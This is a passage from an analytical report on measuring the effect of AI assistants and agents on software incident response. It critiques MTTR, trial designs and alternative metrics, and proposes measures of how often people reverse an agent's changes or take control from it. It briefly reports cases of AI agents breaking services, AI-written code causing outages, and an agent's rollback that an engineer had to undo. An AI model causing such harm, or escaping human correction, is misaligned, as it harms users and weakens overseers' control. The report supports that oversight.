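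ln(1 − 0.3013) = −0.3585

−0.3585 ± 1.96 × 0.1806 = −0.7125 to −0.0045

This converts back to a reduction of between 0.5% and 51%. The data are therefore compatible with a tool that does almost nothing and with one that halves resolution times. The interval is wide despite the 95,522 incidents because they come from only 177 organisations, and incidents within one organisation tend to resemble each other.

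A worse first month and a better third month could mean that analysts needed time to learn the tool, or could just be noise. Testing three months separately gives up to a 14% chance of at least one "significant" result when nothing has changed.

Bono and colleagues state that unobserved confounders prevent a causal conclusion. An organisation that buys an AI security tool may also hire analysts or turn off noisy alerts in the same quarter. A difference-in-differences estimate of the tool's effect would include the effects of those improvements, because the comparison group didn't make them.

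### What a 12-hour cutoff hides

The main analysis includes only incidents that analysts resolved within 12 hours, and a check extends the limit to two days. Such a limit is reasonable in a study of productivity, because a ticket open for a week may have sat untouched in a queue or been left open by mistake, which makes its duration a poor measure of how fast analysts work. But excluding long incidents rules out any conclusion about the tail.

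In the running example, a 12-hour limit would exclude 3% of incidents and 27% of the downtime. A two-day limit would exclude one incident in 700 and 4% of the downtime. Security incidents may have a different distribution, but a time limit would still exclude the longest ones.

The cutoff can also give a wrong impression of the tool's effect, because AI can move an incident from one side of the cutoff to the other. In the earlier set of ten incidents, nine last 70 minutes or less and one lasts 730 minutes, just over 12 hours. The table compares two tools using only the incidents that end within the cutoff.

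| | Incidents under 12 hours | Their geometric mean | Apparent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 9 | 24 minutes | |
| AI halves all ten | 10 | 17 minutes | 30% |
| AI halves nine and stretches the longest to 1,000 minutes | 9 | 12 minutes | 50% |

The more dangerous tool gets the better score because the long incident stays out of its data. The safer tool shortens that incident to 365 minutes, which brings it into the data and raises the average. With thousands of incidents the distortion would be much smaller, but it would still favour a tool that makes long incidents longer.

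Filtering mattered even more in the follow-up study. In *Generative AI in Live Operations*, Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025) examined 378 adopting organisations. With extreme values filtered out, analysts reopened 68% fewer security incidents after adoption. Without the filter, the reduction was 18.9% and not statistically significant (p = 0.137), and the fall in alerts per incident shrank from 22.9% to 13.1%.

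Microsoft's marketing e-book for customers, *From Alert Fatigue to Proactive Defense*, leaves out the caveats. It states that organisations using Security Copilot reported a 30% reduction in MTTR, but that figure is a statistical estimate for one month with very wide error margins. The e-book also gives the 68% without mentioning the 18.9%. Buyers who see such figures should ask how many organisations they are based on, whether long incidents were left out, and whether the result holds when those incidents are included.

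The AI in these studies is also out of date. An agent from late 2026 may help far more than a 2024 assistant did, but it may also do far more harm if it can change the system.

### Staggered rollouts

A company that controls its own rollout can make a better comparison than an outside researcher, because it can decide who gets the tool and when. If it has twelve services, it could give AI to three of them, chosen by lot, at the end of each quarter. Until the last three get it, some services will be working without AI in the same season and under the same management as those that have it.

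The company should compare each new adopter with services that haven't started using AI assistance, rather than with earlier adopters. In the Microsoft data, the benefit didn't appear until the third month, so a service that has just started would seem to be falling behind an early adopter that is still improving.

The comparison ends once every service has the AI tool. By the end of the first year, the twelve services have accumulated 4.5 service-years with AI and 7.5 without. At the running example's rate, the service-years with AI include about 450 ordinary incidents, which is a large sample. But ruling out the break-even rate of severe failures takes 28 service-years without a severe failure, far more than have accumulated. Any loss of skill that takes two years to develop will appear after the comparison has ended.

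### Tossing a coin

Random assignment addresses selection directly, because the difficulty of an incident doesn't affect whether responders get AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated coin flip for most programming tasks to decide whether the developer could use AI. The developers took about 20% longer with it. Those models are long obsolete, but the design suits incidents well. Software can make the random assignment when the first alarm goes off, before anyone has formed a view of the fault.

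However, randomising incidents can measure whether AI shortens them but not whether it causes them, because each incident is assigned to a group only after it has begun. If an agent breaks a service while tidying up a configuration file, the outage is as likely to be assigned to the group without AI as to the group with it, so comparing the groups does not reveal this harm.

A team can randomise larger units instead, such as people. Alibaba did this in customer service, where work arrives in a similar way. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) covers 647 randomly selected workers and 680,676 chats. Everybody worked without the agent for 14 days. For the next 17 days, workers in the treatment group supervised the agent on chats that suited it and handled the rest themselves. A trial like this can test whether supervising an agent makes people better or worse at the work they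 still do alone, the question Kalache raises about on-call engineers. Such a trial is harder to arrange for outages because several people usually respond to the same one.

Another option is to randomise which shifts use AI, for example by tossing a coin for each on-call week. The team then counts incidents that begin during the week, including those the agent causes. But a bad change made on Friday may not break anything until Tuesday, when the next shift is working without AI. The team can leave a gap between the two kinds of week, or trace each incident back to the change that caused it.

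Randomising whole teams or services captures the most of AI's effect, but few companies have enough of them. Six teams can be split into three with AI and three without in 20 ways. If AI makes no difference, there is a 1 in 10 chance that every team in one group will do better than every team in the other. With four teams in each group, the chance is 1 in 35. A company therefore needs at least eight teams for even the most one-sided result to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

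| What the team randomises | What the trial can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Each incident | Duration and reach of incidents that have begun | Incidents that AI causes; lost practice |
| Each shift | Also incidents that begin during the shift | Harm that surfaces later; lost practice |
| Each team or service | Also incidents that AI causes later and, in a long trial, lost practice | Failures of a shared tool that hit both groups; small effects, because there are few teams |

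In any of these trials, random assignment is hardest to enforce during the worst incidents. Managers won't tell engineers to leave the AI tool off during a total outage just because a coin flip assigned the incident to the group without AI. The team should allow such overrides, record them, and still count each incident in its assigned group. Otherwise the worst incidents would move from the group without AI to the group with AI and make the tool look worse than it is. Counting incidents by assignment keeps the overall comparison fair, but both groups will have used AI in their severe failures, so the trial can't measure its effect on them.

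Some teams can no longer realistically work without AI because agents do much of the first response. These teams can instead randomise the agent's permissions, so that it may carry out certain repairs by itself in half of the weeks and may only propose them in the other half. For severe failures, this trial may be more useful than comparing work with and without AI, since Hochstein and others worry most about an agent's power to change the system.

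None of the field studies described here randomly assigned AI to live software outages. The Alibaba trial is the closest in design, and Meta's study is the closest in subject.

### Lessons that carry over

Random assignment makes two groups comparable only if what happens in one doesn't affect the other. In operations, what happens in one group usually does affect the other, because people and agents write down what they learn.

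In the AWS study, the runbooks grew by a third over 17 weeks, from about 61,000 words to 82,000, and some of the additions were the agent's suggestions. An engineer who worked without the agent in the final week would still have had that advice in the runbooks. This makes AI look less useful than it is, since the group without AI gets some of the benefit. AI can also look more useful than it is if an engineer working without it solves a new kind of fault and the agent learns the solution from the closed ticket, because that improves the AI group's results the next time the fault occurs.

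In the Kiro team's account from August 2026, Somarouthu reports that the agent chooses from 107 playbooks, each for one situation, and drafts new ones for engineers to review. After one rate-limiting incident, the relevant playbook gained a step the same night. The system also stores each correction from an engineer and supplies it to every later session.

A shared store also spreads mistakes. Somarouthu says the software that captures lessons once accepted whatever text was pending. D'Antonio and Xie advise keeping an agent away from its own earlier feedback, because that feedback can lead it to bad solutions. One wrong lesson can affect every later investigation, so the incidents handled by an agent that uses the store aren't independent tests of the agent.

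A team can give the two groups separate runbooks and lesson stores, which is practical when it randomises whole services. It can also freeze the store during the trial, but then it tests a weaker tool than the team will actually use.

The Kiro account also illustrates what we can and can't learn from a field report. In one case that looked like a capacity shortage across a whole model, the agent matched each error to the server group it came from and found that two groups produced 96.5% of the errors. An engineer could have done this, but probably not in the middle of the night on a weekend.

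But the account's main figure, a median of 13.6 minutes, measures how quickly the agent produces a diagnosis, not how often the diagnosis is right or whether users got their service back sooner. The comparison with human response also depends on the assumption that nobody would have started investigating by 2:46 on a Sunday morning. To get evidence about safety, the team could randomly sample a month's roughly 250 investigations and have engineers who haven't seen the agent's diagnoses work out the causes. If 5% of its diagnoses were wrong, that would be about 12 a month. Because an agent that mostly reads can hardly break anything directly, even an excellent record would be weak evidence for letting one make repairs.

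### Trials on set tasks

Edelman (2024), in a set of Microsoft slides titled *Selected Copilot Experiments*, calls field experiments the gold standard. Edelman says the company also ran laboratory experiments because it is hard to measure in the field whether work got better or faster, and because customers' data are private.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues describe the first trial of Security Copilot. They built a test environment and set four tasks, such as summarising a security incident and explaining a script. Security professionals were 7% more accurate and 22% faster with the tool, according to Microsoft's *The AI-powered CISO*, and novices gained more.

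Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, tested 181 freelancers on tasks such as working out why users couldn't sign in. Freelancers with Copilot scored 34.53% higher and, adjusted for accuracy, took 29.79% less time. The gain depended heavily on the task. Copilot users reported 146% more of the relevant facts in open-ended answers, but their 12% improvement on multiple-choice questions wasn't statistically significant. A quarter of the control group said they had used some other AI tool, so the trial may understate the benefit of AI in general.

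These trials assigned the tool at random, so they are much better evidence of cause and effect than the live study. But every task had a known answer, the data were simulated, and participants could only read the data. Nobody could make an outage worse, so the trials couldn't have detected even a large shift in the tail.

Replaying real incidents gets a little closer to comparing real operations. *Diviner* includes a test in which the same AI model, Claude, investigated past incidents with and without Meta's system around it. Both versions investigated the same incidents, so neither had easier cases. Meta's system raised the score for finding the exact cause by 11 percentage points, with an interval of 3 to 20. A replay can't show how people would have reacted to the diagnosis or whether the repair would have worked. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) therefore treats replay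 as one stage, followed by a supervised pilot in real work and then limited use in production.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, October 2025) is the trial that comes closest to addressing rare failures, though it concerns email. In it, 167 security analysts judged messages that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Some analysts saw an AI agent's verdicts and others worked alone. The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 original messages, so Bono altered some of its verdicts to see what analysts would do when it was wrong.

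The agent greatly improved average performance, with analysts finding up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, partly because they could skip the messages it had cleared. But when the researchers had them check those messages too, analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly called harmless, compared with 17% for analysts working alone.

With an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails, analysts with and without its help would miss roughly the same number, because its correct warnings would prevent about as many misses as its errors cause. But nearly half of the assisted analysts' misses would be emails the agent also got wrong, compared with about a fifth for analysts working alone. A second analyst who sees the same verdict is therefore a weaker safeguard, because they are more likely to repeat the first analyst's mistake.

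Bono concludes that analysts can and should skip what the agent clears, without reducing protection. His evidence on protection is weaker than his evidence on speed. He had asked whether the share of malicious emails caught would stay within about 3 percentage points of manual work. With an 80% agent, analysts alone caught 79% and analysts working with the agent caught 70%. After an adjustment for experience, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant, so it remains unclear whether the gap is within his limit.

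### Changes that AI writes

AI also affects operations by writing changes that engineers release. In Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses*, the company's AI assistant found the cause of an incident in 8 minutes, while the on-call engineer took 28. The company presents this as 3.5 times faster, based on one incident. The cause was a database query written by AI, which had worked in testing and passed a thorough review before it broke the production database.

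A company that starts using AI both to write changes and to resolve incidents in the same year can't separate the two effects with a before-and-after comparison. If incidents became more frequent but repairs got faster, the effects would partly cancel out in total downtime, and MTTR would reflect only the repairs. Evidence on AI-written changes is therefore of little use for judging tools that resolve incidents, although those changes do affect how many incidents there are to resolve.

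The broadest evidence is a survey by DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) summarises answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Respondents who used AI more reported higher throughput (their teams delivered more changes) but lower stability (roughly, more of those changes failed or needed rework). Harvey told TechTarget that the improvements were real but not huge. The answers are self-reported and come from a single point in time, and a team under pressure to release quickly might both adopt AI sooner and break more things.

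Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work, based its 2026 report on records rather than opinions. The report covers 22,000 developers over two years and compares each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI adoption. Monthly incidents were 57.9% higher in the high-adoption periods, and incidents per merged code change were 242.7% higher. In its summary, Faros first describes the second increase as the probability of an incident more than tripling, then explains that the measure is a ratio, not a probability.

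The two figures are hard to reconcile. In a single organisation they could both be true only if merged changes had fallen by 54%, yet Faros reports that merges per developer rose 16.2%. With a constant number of developers, the increases in incidents and merges imply about 36% more incidents per change, not 243%. Faros may have averaged each organisation's percentage change, in which case a few organisations that started with almost no incidents could dominate the result. Most of the high-adoption periods also came later, so growth in traffic or better incident reporting could explain part of the rise.

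DORA and Faros disagree about who is at risk. Harvey (2025) writes in *DORA 2025* that AI often reduces stability if a team's foundations aren't solid, which suggests that good testing and quick feedback protect teams. Faros says that the strongest organisations in its data deteriorated just like the others, and argues that surveys miss this because developers feel productive. Faros has better data on the events themselves, but it also sells the alternative to surveys. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* takes a middle position. At many organisations the share of changes that fail now swings by 3 percentage points either way, against an industry benchmark of 4%, and DX thinks AI amplified this existing volatility.

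The most alarming numbers are the least informative. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports a survey of 300 engineering leaders by Undo, which sells debugging tools. In it, 81% said their organisation had had an incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. But a large company has many incidents, and one is enough for a yes. If a company has 50 incidents in six months and AI-written code plays a part in each with a probability of only 3.3%, the chance of at least one is

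1 − (1 − 0.033)⁵⁰ = 81%

In the same survey, 93% said that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis. This figure concerns AI in repair rather than coding, and it has the same weakness, since it doesn't show how often diagnoses were wrong with or without AI.

Companies can already get better evidence about individual changes from canary tests, in which they release a new version to some randomly chosen devices and keep the old version on others. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) applies this to a release that might leak memory. Some devices crash within minutes and others only after hours, so a test that ends too soon makes the new version look safe. A company could record which releases AI wrote and compare their failure rate in canary tests with that of other releases of similar size and difficulty.

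Canary tests work for faults that hit one device at a time. But a query that brings down a shared database, like the one at Grafana Labs, would also affect devices running the old version, so comparing the two versions could show no difference even during a total outage.

Total harm to users depends on both effects. If AI-written changes raised the number of ordinary incidents in the running example by 57.9%, as in Faros's data, and AI assistance halved the duration of each, yearly harm would fall from 153 full-outage minutes to 121. This is a 21% reduction, while MTTR would fall by 50%. To explain the difference, the team has to record separately whether AI wrote the change that caused each incident and whether AI helped to end it.

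## Metrics proposed in place of the average

Engineers and researchers have proposed many replacements for MTTR. Most vary less than the average does, so a team can detect a tool's effect on ordinary incidents sooner. Fewer would reveal a change in the tail.

In the earlier set of ten incidents, nine last between 8 and 70 minutes and the other lasts 730. Suppose an AI tool halves the duration of the nine shorter incidents but lengthens the longest to 1,000 minutes.

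| Measure | How to calculate it | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Middle of the sorted list | 27.5 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Geometric mean | Average the logarithms, then convert back | 34 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Trimmed mean | Average without the shortest and longest | 33 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 90th percentile | Duration that 90% of incidents do not exceed | 70 minutes | 35 minutes |
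| Share within 30 minutes | Incidents of up to 30 minutes ÷ all incidents | 60% | 80% |
| Long incidents | Number over 60 minutes | 2 | 1 |
| MTTR | Total ÷ number of incidents | 100 minutes | 114 minutes |
| Expected shortfall | Average of the longest 10% | 730 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| Log index | Add up ln(duration ÷ 60) for incidents over 60 minutes | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Total downtime | Add up the durations | 1,000 minutes | 1,135 minutes |

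The first six measures improve even though downtime rises. The last four get worse, but only because the records include the long incident. In a period without a long incident, all ten would improve.

### The ordinary incident

Benninghoff recommends the geometric mean as a summary of the typical incident. In the running example, detecting the effect of a tool that halves every duration takes 52 incidents from each period with the geometric mean. It takes about 82 with the median, because the median doesn't reflect how far the other incidents lie from the middle of the list.

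The geometric mean also estimates the size of a large effect fairly well. When Benninghoff simulated a true cut of 50% with 100 incidents in each group, half of the measured cuts fell between 44% and 55%.

Some companies already report a median but still call it MTTR. GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, a page of the software company's public handbook, defines MTTR as the median time to recovery over a rolling 30 days, with a target of under 30 minutes. Two companies' MTTRs may therefore not be comparable, because one may be a mean and the other a median. A 30-day window is also short for a small service. The running example has about eight incidents in that time, so its monthly median could easily be 40 minutes or 120 minutes with no change in the service.

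A team can improve both measures by opening records for trivial faults, which helps no one. An AI agent that clears easy faults without opening records makes both measures worse. Reports should therefore always give the number of incidents beside the typical duration.

The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the extreme values before averaging. Brooker dislikes it for recovery times because it discards the long outages, which dominate what customers experience. He adds that a program can often hide a slow request by giving up and retrying, but can't hide an outage that way. His objection applies to any team that trims its data and then ignores what it removed. Electric utilities also trim when they leave major storm days out of their yearly reliability figures, which is reasonable if they measure the storms separately.

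### Percentiles and counts of long incidents

A high percentile describes longer incidents than the median does, but detecting a change in it takes more data. The 95th percentile in the running example is 9.1 hours, and detecting a halving of it takes about 230 incidents per period. According to Benninghoff, Davidovič's report on MTTR found that neither the median nor the 95th percentile worked well for detecting a 10% improvement.

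Percentiles also change with the mix of incidents. If AI resolved the shortest 50 of the service's 100 incidents before anyone declared them, the 95th percentile duration of the rest would be 13.5 hours, almost 50% higher than before, even though no incident had become longer.

The *Industry benchmark report* from incident.io, which sells incident-management software, suggests tracking the 90th or 95th percentile alongside the median and watching whether the gap grows. This can reveal some changes in the tail. In the earlier example of lost practice, where AI halves the duration of the 90 shorter incidents but the longest ten take 30% longer, the 95th percentile rises from about 8 times the median to about 20 times. With a year of records from each period, the team would have roughly a two-in-three chance of a significant result.

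The gap wouldn't show a new kind of severe failure. At the break-even rate of one extra 12-hour outage every 9.4 years, the outage would be one of about 940 incidents, far beyond the 95th percentile.

A simpler metric is the number of incidents that exceed a fixed duration. GitLab counts those that took more than 60 minutes to mitigate, wants the number to trend towards zero, and uses the same threshold to decide whether a retrospective is mandatory. It also aims to mitigate over 80% of incidents in its two highest severity classes within 30 minutes.

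The choice of threshold matters a lot. The table shows, for three thresholds, how many incidents the running example would have above the threshold and how long each period must last for an 80% chance of detecting the halving.

| Threshold | Incidents a year without AI | With every duration halved | Years needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 55 | 33 | 1.5 |
| 4 hours | 16 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 12 hours | 3.1 | 0.8 | 4.9 |

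Raising the threshold from one hour to four makes a halving of durations almost no harder to detect, because the halving removes a larger share of the longer incidents. A team like this one should therefore probably count incidents over four hours, which better reflect the tail. Even then, an incident of four and a half hours counts the same as one of four days, so the team should also list the longest incidents.

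A count of incidents that exceed a time threshold is harder to dilute with trivial incidents than a percentage is. If a team mitigates seven of ten serious incidents within 30 minutes, it misses GitLab's 80% target. Adding ten trivial incidents that end in a minute raises the share to 85%, but the number of incidents over 60 minutes stays the same. The blog post *Rethinking MTTR* warns that when promotions depend on MTTR, teams may split large incidents into smaller ones or change what counts as an incident. Splitting can also lower the count, because a 90-minute incident recorded as two 45-minute incidents is no longer included in a count of incidents over an hour.

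GitLab's metrics also leave out incidents without a recorded resolution time, so a very long incident isn't counted until it ends.

### The average of the worst incidents

Expected shortfall is the average of the worst few per cent of cases. It comes from finance, where it's also known as conditional value at risk. In the running example, the longest 5% of incidents average 17.7 hours.

A metric computed from the tail responds to changes there. For example, the five worst incidents of a normal year average about 11 full-outage minutes each. AI assistance that halves every incident's duration lowers this average to 5, but in a year when it also causes a 12-hour outage for everyone, the average rises to about 150.

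In most years that outage doesn't happen, and the measure shows a clear improvement. The measure is noisy even in those years. One year's figure for the longest 5% of durations has a standard error of about 40%, and reducing that to 10% would take 16 years of data.

This kind of average is harder to estimate for power cuts. In *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, Ahmad and Dobson (2026) tested it on records from five American utilities. To estimate it with a 10% standard error, a utility would need between 700 and about 420,000 large events, depending on the utility and the distribution assumed for the tail. These figures assume that no blackout can be worse than everyone losing power for a month. Without that limit, the average for three of the utilities would never converge, because their tail indices were below 1.

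Padding the records with small incidents lowers expected shortfall too. If a team doubles its incident count with trivial entries, the worst 5% becomes ten incidents instead of five, and the average duration of this group falls from 17.7 hours to 12.4. Averaging the worst five incidents each year, however many are recorded, avoids this.

### Logarithms of large events

Ahmad and Dobson's remedy is to take logarithms before averaging. They set out two such measures in *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026). As in their study of restoration times, they first group overlapping power-line outages into events. An event is large if it has at least N_L outages, and in their data N_L is 10. For n large events with N₁ to Nₙ outages each, the Average Large Event Number of Outages is

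ALENO = [ln(N₁/(N_L − 0.5)) + … + ln(Nₙ/(N_L − 0.5))] ÷ n

The 0.5 is a correction for the fact that outages come in whole numbers. The Large Event Number of Outages Resilience Index multiplies this by the number of large events a year:

LENORI = ALENO × large events per year

ALENO measures only how big the large events are, while LENORI also rises when they become more frequent. Suppose a utility has four large events in two years, with 12, 15, 40 and 300 outages. The logarithms are 0.23, 0.46, 1.44 and 3.45, so ALENO is 1.40 and LENORI is 2.79. If the largest event had 600 outages instead of 300, ALENO would rise by 12%, but the ordinary average by 82%.

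The mathematical reason for this steadiness is short. Suppose the size of large events follows a power law with tail index α. The chance that the logarithm of an event's size, relative to the threshold, exceeds x is then

P(ln(size/threshold) > x) = P(size > threshold × e^x) = e^(−αx)

The logarithms follow an exponential distribution, whose mean and standard deviation are both 1/α. The average of n logarithms therefore has a relative standard error of about 1/√n, even if α is so low that the sizes themselves have no finite mean. The reciprocal of ALENO is essentially the Hill estimate, an established estimate of the tail index.

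LENORI varies a little more because the number of large events also varies, and its relative error is about √2/√n. Ahmad and Dobson calculate that the utility in their study needs 199 large events, or just over two years of records, for a 10% error. Without logarithms, it would need 1,090 events, or nearly 12 years of records.

The index can also be calculated separately for each cause. Large events caused by weather had an ALENO of 1.99, compared with 0.97 for those caused by trees, so the weather events were typically much bigger. But the utility had about 47 tree events a year and only 5 weather events, so LENORI was 45.3 for trees and 9.6 for weather. Ahmad and Dobson conclude that trimming trees would help more than hardening the lines against weather, if each measure reduced outages in the events it targets by 10%.

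A software team could use the same method, preferably in the SALEDI version, which replaces the number of outages with customer minutes lost per customer served, equivalent to minutes of full outage. Grouping overlapping faults into one event would prevent teams from improving the score by splitting incidents. The team could also score incidents in which AI acted separately from the rest, and the two scores would add up to the total.

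The data requirement is harder to meet in the running example. The five utilities had between 40 and 134 large events a year. If the threshold counts a tenth of the example's incidents as large, it has ten a year and needs 20 years of data for a 10% error, or five years for a 20% error.

A more serious problem for judging AI is that logarithms make the index more stable by giving less weight to the largest events. In the running example, the threshold is 3.5 full-outage minutes. A 12-hour outage for everyone does about 97 times as much harm as the average incident above that threshold, but adds only nine times as much to the index.

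| The running example | Harm a year, in full-outage minutes | Log index a year | Average log size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 153 | 5.9 | 0.59 |
| AI halves every duration | 76.5 | 1.6 | 0.49 |
| AI halves every duration and causes one extra 12-hour outage every 9.4 years | 153 | 2.2 | 0.64 |

In the last row, the extra outages cancel the whole benefit, yet the log index is 63% lower than without AI. The average log size rises from 0.59 to 0.64, but after 9.4 years with AI it would be based on about 32 large events and have a standard error of about 18%, too large to distinguish the rise from chance. These measures are useful to a utility that wants to know whether its storms are getting worse, but they would be a poor way to prove that an agent is safe.

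### Total harm and error budgets

Total full-outage minutes don't have this distortion, since each minute counts in full. Padding or splitting the records doesn't change the total, as long as the pieces cover the same minutes and users. The easiest way to game the metric is to understate how many users an incident reached.

Total harm is an unstable metric. If the running example has a severe failure about once in ten years, estimating its yearly harm with a 10% standard error takes more than a century of data. A team should still publish the total, with the largest incident shown separately, but it can't expect to compare two short periods by their totals.

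A service level objective (SLO) turns the same idea into a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The failures that the target permits are the error budget. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so if requests arrive steadily, a 99.9% target allows

43,200 × 0.001 = 43.2 full-outage minutes

In the running example, ordinary incidents use about 29% of this budget, and halving their durations reduces that to 15%. A 12-hour outage that affects everyone uses 720 minutes, or nearly 17 months of budget.

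Whether an SLO reveals a tail shift depends on how the team reports it. If the report gives only how many months the service met its target, a 44-minute outage and a 12-hour one both count as one miss. Reporting how much of the error budget was used, including any overrun, preserves the difference. A loose target, or one that excludes maintenance and certain errors, can also hide a tail shift.

The VOID's 2022 report lists SLOs, an established practice, first among its replacements for MTTR. According to the security magazine CSO, the report also acknowledges that SLOs measure only past performance and omit known risks and any near miss that didn't affect the objective.

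### Whether to stop using durations

The VOID's researchers would go further than replacing the mean. Benninghoff quotes them as saying that "organizations should stop using MTTX, or TTx data in general", which covers medians, geometric means and every other summary of incident times.

Nash, who leads the VOID's research, traces mean time to repair to factory production lines, where the same part breaks in the same way and takes a predictable time to fix. She argues that software incidents differ too much for the metric to work. A team can't learn from a single number that combines them why it had an outage or how close it is to the next one, and the number would be reliable only with thousands of incidents.

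Benninghoff agrees that teams should drop the mean but thinks it's a mistake to abandon durations. His simulations show that two years of records from one organisation can reveal a 50% cut in duration, and that combined records from many organisations can reveal a much smaller one. He points out that Davidovič's report makes an exception for large datasets of repeatable failures, such as the hard-disk statistics that the storage company Backblaze publishes.

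He also cites DORA's surveys, in which recovery time correlates with other signs of a well-run software team. This is weaker support than his simulations. Respondents choose among categories such as an hour, a day or a week, so the surveys measure impressions, and someone who thinks well of their team may answer every question favorably.

For AI assistance, Benninghoff's argument is stronger when it comes to ordinary incidents. Vendors advertise cuts in incident duration of half or more, and a team can check a claim of that size with the durations it already records. Without those durations, the team would have to rely on the vendor's claim.

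But Nash's objection grows stronger as the AI improves. If agents take over the repeatable faults, the faults left for people to handle will have less and less in common, so their typical duration will become less informative each year. Neither side gives any reason to trust durations as a guide to severe failures.

In *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, De Vesine and Luck (2025), reliability engineers at the monitoring software company Datadog, agree that MTTR and raw incident counts produce spurious insights and perverse incentives, especially because incidents are infrequent. But they say engineers can't simply tell a business to stop measuring. Their talk offers a starting list of alternative metrics, a way for teams to build their own, and help in explaining the purpose of incident management to less technical colleagues.

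### People, near misses and single incidents

The VOID's other proposals concern the effort an incident required of people. They draw on Laura Maguire's 2020 doctoral dissertation at Ohio State University, which studied how much work it takes responders to coordinate with each other. Nash suggests recording how many people worked on an incident, from how many teams, with which tools and in how many chat channels. She would also record whether other incidents were happening at the same time and whether executives or the press office became involved.

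Suppose one incident occupies two engineers for six hours, and another occupies 15 people for one hour. The first lasts six times as long but requires 12 person-hours, compared with 15 for the second. The second also interrupts far more of the company, which its duration doesn't show.

Counts of the people and teams involved in each incident could give some warning of a shift in the tail. If AI handles the routine faults, the typical incident should need fewer people. If engineers are also coming to understand their systems less well, the hardest incidents may need more people and more teams. Nobody has established how many incidents it would take to detect this, and a manager could improve the figure by discouraging people from joining incident calls. *Mean Time to WTF* (Forsgren, 2026) proposes a related measure, the friction that reliability engineers meet in their daily work. Forsgren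 expects AI to increase this friction by producing more code and larger changes.

The VOID also recommends that teams study near misses. Nash's slides describe one that GitLab wrote up in 2019 as "The Consul Outage That Never Happened". An engineer noticed that a database server in a test environment couldn't reconnect after a restart. The cause was an expired security certificate, and the team had lost the key it needed to issue a new one. The live site was still running only because its existing connections had stayed open. Any interruption would have made servers across the fleet refuse new connections, and every repair the team considered involved restarting all the services at once.

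Users noticed nothing, so this event would add zero to every measure of duration or harm. It still revealed more about GitLab's risk of a severe failure than many ordinary incidents combined would have.

Nash advises against counting near misses, even though they are more common than disasters, and particularly against dividing their number by the number of incidents. Nobody can find them all, and a rising count may only mean that people are looking harder. It's also unclear what qualifies as a near miss. CSO gives two of the VOID's unclear cases: a system that is down while another serves saved copies of its pages, and backups that fail for a month before anybody notices. *The Un-Incident* (Deuschl, 2025) recommends spending less time on classifying such events and more on learning from them.

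Some safety margins can be measured directly. In Nash's talk, engineers describe a system that used to keep 20 hours of customer data on disk, so they could replay it if the main store became corrupted. After a redesign, they could replay only a few hours. A team could track a margin like this every day, without waiting for a failure, and set an alarm for when an AI-written change reduces it.

John Allspaw would put most of the effort into studying individual incidents closely. In an essay for Adaptive Capacity Labs, the consultancy he co-founded, he describes an incident that lasted 54 minutes and asks what else anyone can learn from that number. He calls times, counts and severity levels "shallow data". Two incidents that last equally long can differ completely in how much they surprised people and how risky the repairs were.

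He would rather ask how responders decide they need help, which logs and graphs they distrust, and what experienced engineers know that nobody has written down. For a team with an AI agent, the same approach would mean asking when people began to doubt its diagnosis and why they kept following it.

This kind of study needs only one incident, and may be the only way to discover a failure that no existing category covers. It can't show whether such failures are becoming more common, and an investigator who already distrusts the AI may blame it too readily. Aviation has long studied near misses, but the VOID describes the practice as fledgling in software.

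### What the agent did and who undid it

None of these proposals measures an AI agent's own actions. GitLab's handbook page includes the share of serious incidents that an alert detected before anyone declared them, but no measure of what software did next. An agent that opens its own incidents from alerts would automatically raise that share. The three measures below are suggestions and lack the track record of an SLO or a geometric mean. A team can calculate them from the minimum record described earlier.

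The first is the reversal rate:

reversal rate = agent's changes that someone had to undo ÷ all changes the agent made

If an agent makes 400 changes in a year and engineers undo 12, the undo rate is 3%, with a 95% range of roughly 2% to 5%. The team would need about 750 changes from each period, or under two years of this agent's work per period, to detect a doubling from 3% to 6%. Detecting a doubling in severe failures would take 227 service-years per group.

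The agent's reversal rate should appear beside the rate for changes made by people and the harm that the reversed changes caused. One reversed change that took down the login page matters more than twelve that nobody outside the team noticed. A falling rate may mean that the agent has improved, but the rate also falls if engineers stop checking its changes or repair the damage with a new change instead of reversing the old one.

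The takeover rate is the share of incidents handled by the agent in which a person took control. The team should count takeovers the agent requested separately from those it didn't. Owners want the agent to call an engineer when it meets an unfamiliar fault, so a target of fewer takeovers would penalise good behaviour. Unrequested takeovers are worrying when the agent has already changed something.

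Time to regain control runs from when a person decides to take over until the agent has stopped acting and its harmful changes are gone. In the invented record from the earlier section, the agent rolled back a release at 02:22, and an engineer took over at 02:31 and undid the rollback at 02:40, so regaining control took nine minutes. Users waited another 40 minutes for the service to recover. The team should record that wait separately, because the original fault may have caused much of it.

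This measure is the closest to the late, confused takeover that Hochstein fears, but takeovers are rare. If the times have a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, detecting a doubling in the typical time requires about 33 takeovers per period, which would take several years at ten takeovers a year. Drills can provide more data. The team should always report the longest time as well as the median, since the median could be nine minutes even if one takeover lasted all night.

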